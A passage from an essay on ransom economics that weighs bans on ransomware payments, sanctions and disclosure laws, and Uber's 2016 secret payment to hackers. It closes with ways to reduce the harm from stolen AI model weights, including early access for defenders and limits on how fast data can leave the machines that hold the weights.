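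The strongest objection to a ban on ransom payments is that it hurts victims who would have gained by paying. Dey and Lahiri's *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* models two companies that criminals may attack in each period. A company that pays saves money now but makes attacks on both companies more likely in the next period.

For example, the chance of an attack on each company might be 10% a year if neither paid the year before, 30% if one paid and 50% if both did. With a ransom of $10 million and a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the model gives these results:

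| Cost of refusing once | What the companies do without a ban | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| below $12.2 million | both refuse | none |
| $12.2 million to $12.8 million | one pays and the other refuses | lowers their total losses but hurts the one that would have paid |
| $12.8 million to $15.6 million | both pay | helps both |
| above $15.6 million | both pay | hurts both |

If refusing costs $14 million, a ban on paying ransoms lowers the present value of each company's expected losses from $14.1 million to $12.6 million. Both companies would like to stop paying, but neither wants to stop alone, and they can't check on each other because ransoms are secret. If refusing costs $20 million, a ban raises those losses from $14.1 million to $18 million.

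The model assumes that payment always restores the company's files and that attacks depend only on what these two companies do, but real criminals have victims around the world. If the participants in RUSI's workshop were right that Britain accounts for only a small share of those victims, a British ban would do little to reduce attacks on Britain, and the model would more likely be an argument against the ban. A ban agreed by many countries would reduce attacks more.

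A ban on paying hurts a victim less when paying would help it less. If the developer in the running example faces a demand for $15 million, paying would leave it only $5 million better off on average, so a ban would cost it that much. A hospital that needs its records to treat patients could lose far more. Brookings argues that a ban would hurt small and medium businesses most, and doubts that prosecutors would try to jail hospital executives for paying to save lives.

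A tax on ransoms would be less severe than a ban, because victims with the most to lose could still pay. Governments would have trouble collecting the tax on payments they didn't know about. The University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* reports that Dey and Lahiri consider taxes and subsidies in a later paper.

### Sanctions, disclosure and Uber's secret deal

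Existing laws make some payments riskier. The US Treasury has warned since 2020 that a victim may face penalties for paying a sanctioned criminal even if it didn't know who he was. If a developer sees a 30% chance that a payment would lead to a $10 million penalty, it should lower the most it will pay by $3 million. The risk depends on enforcement, and Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

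Disclosure laws reduce what a thief can sell. If $30 million of the developer's $100 million loss would come from customers learning about the theft, and the law requires the developer to tell them anyway, the thief's silence can protect only the other $70 million. With p − q at 0.2, the most the developer should pay falls from $20 million to $14 million.

Britain's new plan would require medium and large companies to report attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days, and to disclose any ransom after paying it. Martin reports that an earlier version would have required companies to tell the government before they paid. The new reports could fill gaps in the record of who pays, but 28 days is too soon to capture many of the attackers' broken promises. PowerSchool's customers, for example, received new demands about five months after the original theft.

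Uber's secret deal with two hackers in 2016 shows why companies may want to avoid disclosure. The hackers had copied data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme that normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. After identifying them, Uber had them sign again under their real names.

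Uber could now have the men arrested if they published the data, so their names served as a hostage in Williamson's sense. The men had a hostage too, because they could reveal the theft, which Uber was hiding from the Federal Trade Commission while the agency was already investigating its security. Uber later said it had seen no evidence of misuse, so the deal may have held, although a secret sale would have been hard to detect.

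New managers disclosed the theft in November 2017, and Uber later paid $148 million to settle with US states, nearly 1,500 times the ransom. Both hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, the company's former security chief, of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime, and he received probation. Prosecutors said the hackers went on to attack other companies. Secrecy had given both sides a reason to keep the deal, but it also led to most of Uber's legal costs.

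### Making the stolen thing worth less

A victim can also lower D, the damage the threat would do. The usual method against ransomware is a backup, and *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models the choice of how much to spend on backups together with whether to pay. A backup doesn't help a developer whose weights have been copied, because it still has its own copy, so it needs to reduce what others can do with the stolen one.

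In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the most dangerous of the hacking tools stolen from the NSA, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tools. Press reports said the NSA had warned the company. The fix made the tool useless against any computer that installed it, without anyone having to find the thieves or trust them.

The fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry began to spread, yet the attack still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. This is good evidence that a fix can lower the value of a stolen tool, and that the benefit depends on how quickly others install it.

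Giving defenders early access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, applies the same idea before a theft. If defenders fix half the flaws that a stolen model could exploit, a release should do less damage, but the damage probably won't fall by half, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Nobody has measured how much early access reduces the harm from a theft.

Early access also creates more places to steal from. If 50 partners each have a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 22%. Outsiders got into Mythos through a contractor's credentials. Early access is safer when partners use the model on the developer's machines, where the developer can cut off an intruder.

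If a model gives advice on biological weapons, lowering D means making that advice harder to use, because repairing software doesn't help. For instance, companies that make DNA can check their orders for dangerous sequences. Some already do, but whoever has the model can still order from the others.

Better security for the weights reduces the chance that a developer faces a demand. RAND has defined five levels of protection, the highest meant to stop the most capable states, and judged in 2024 that companies couldn't yet reach that level. One proposal is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which would give the developer time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an insider with permission to change it, so the developer would also have to require a second person to approve any change.
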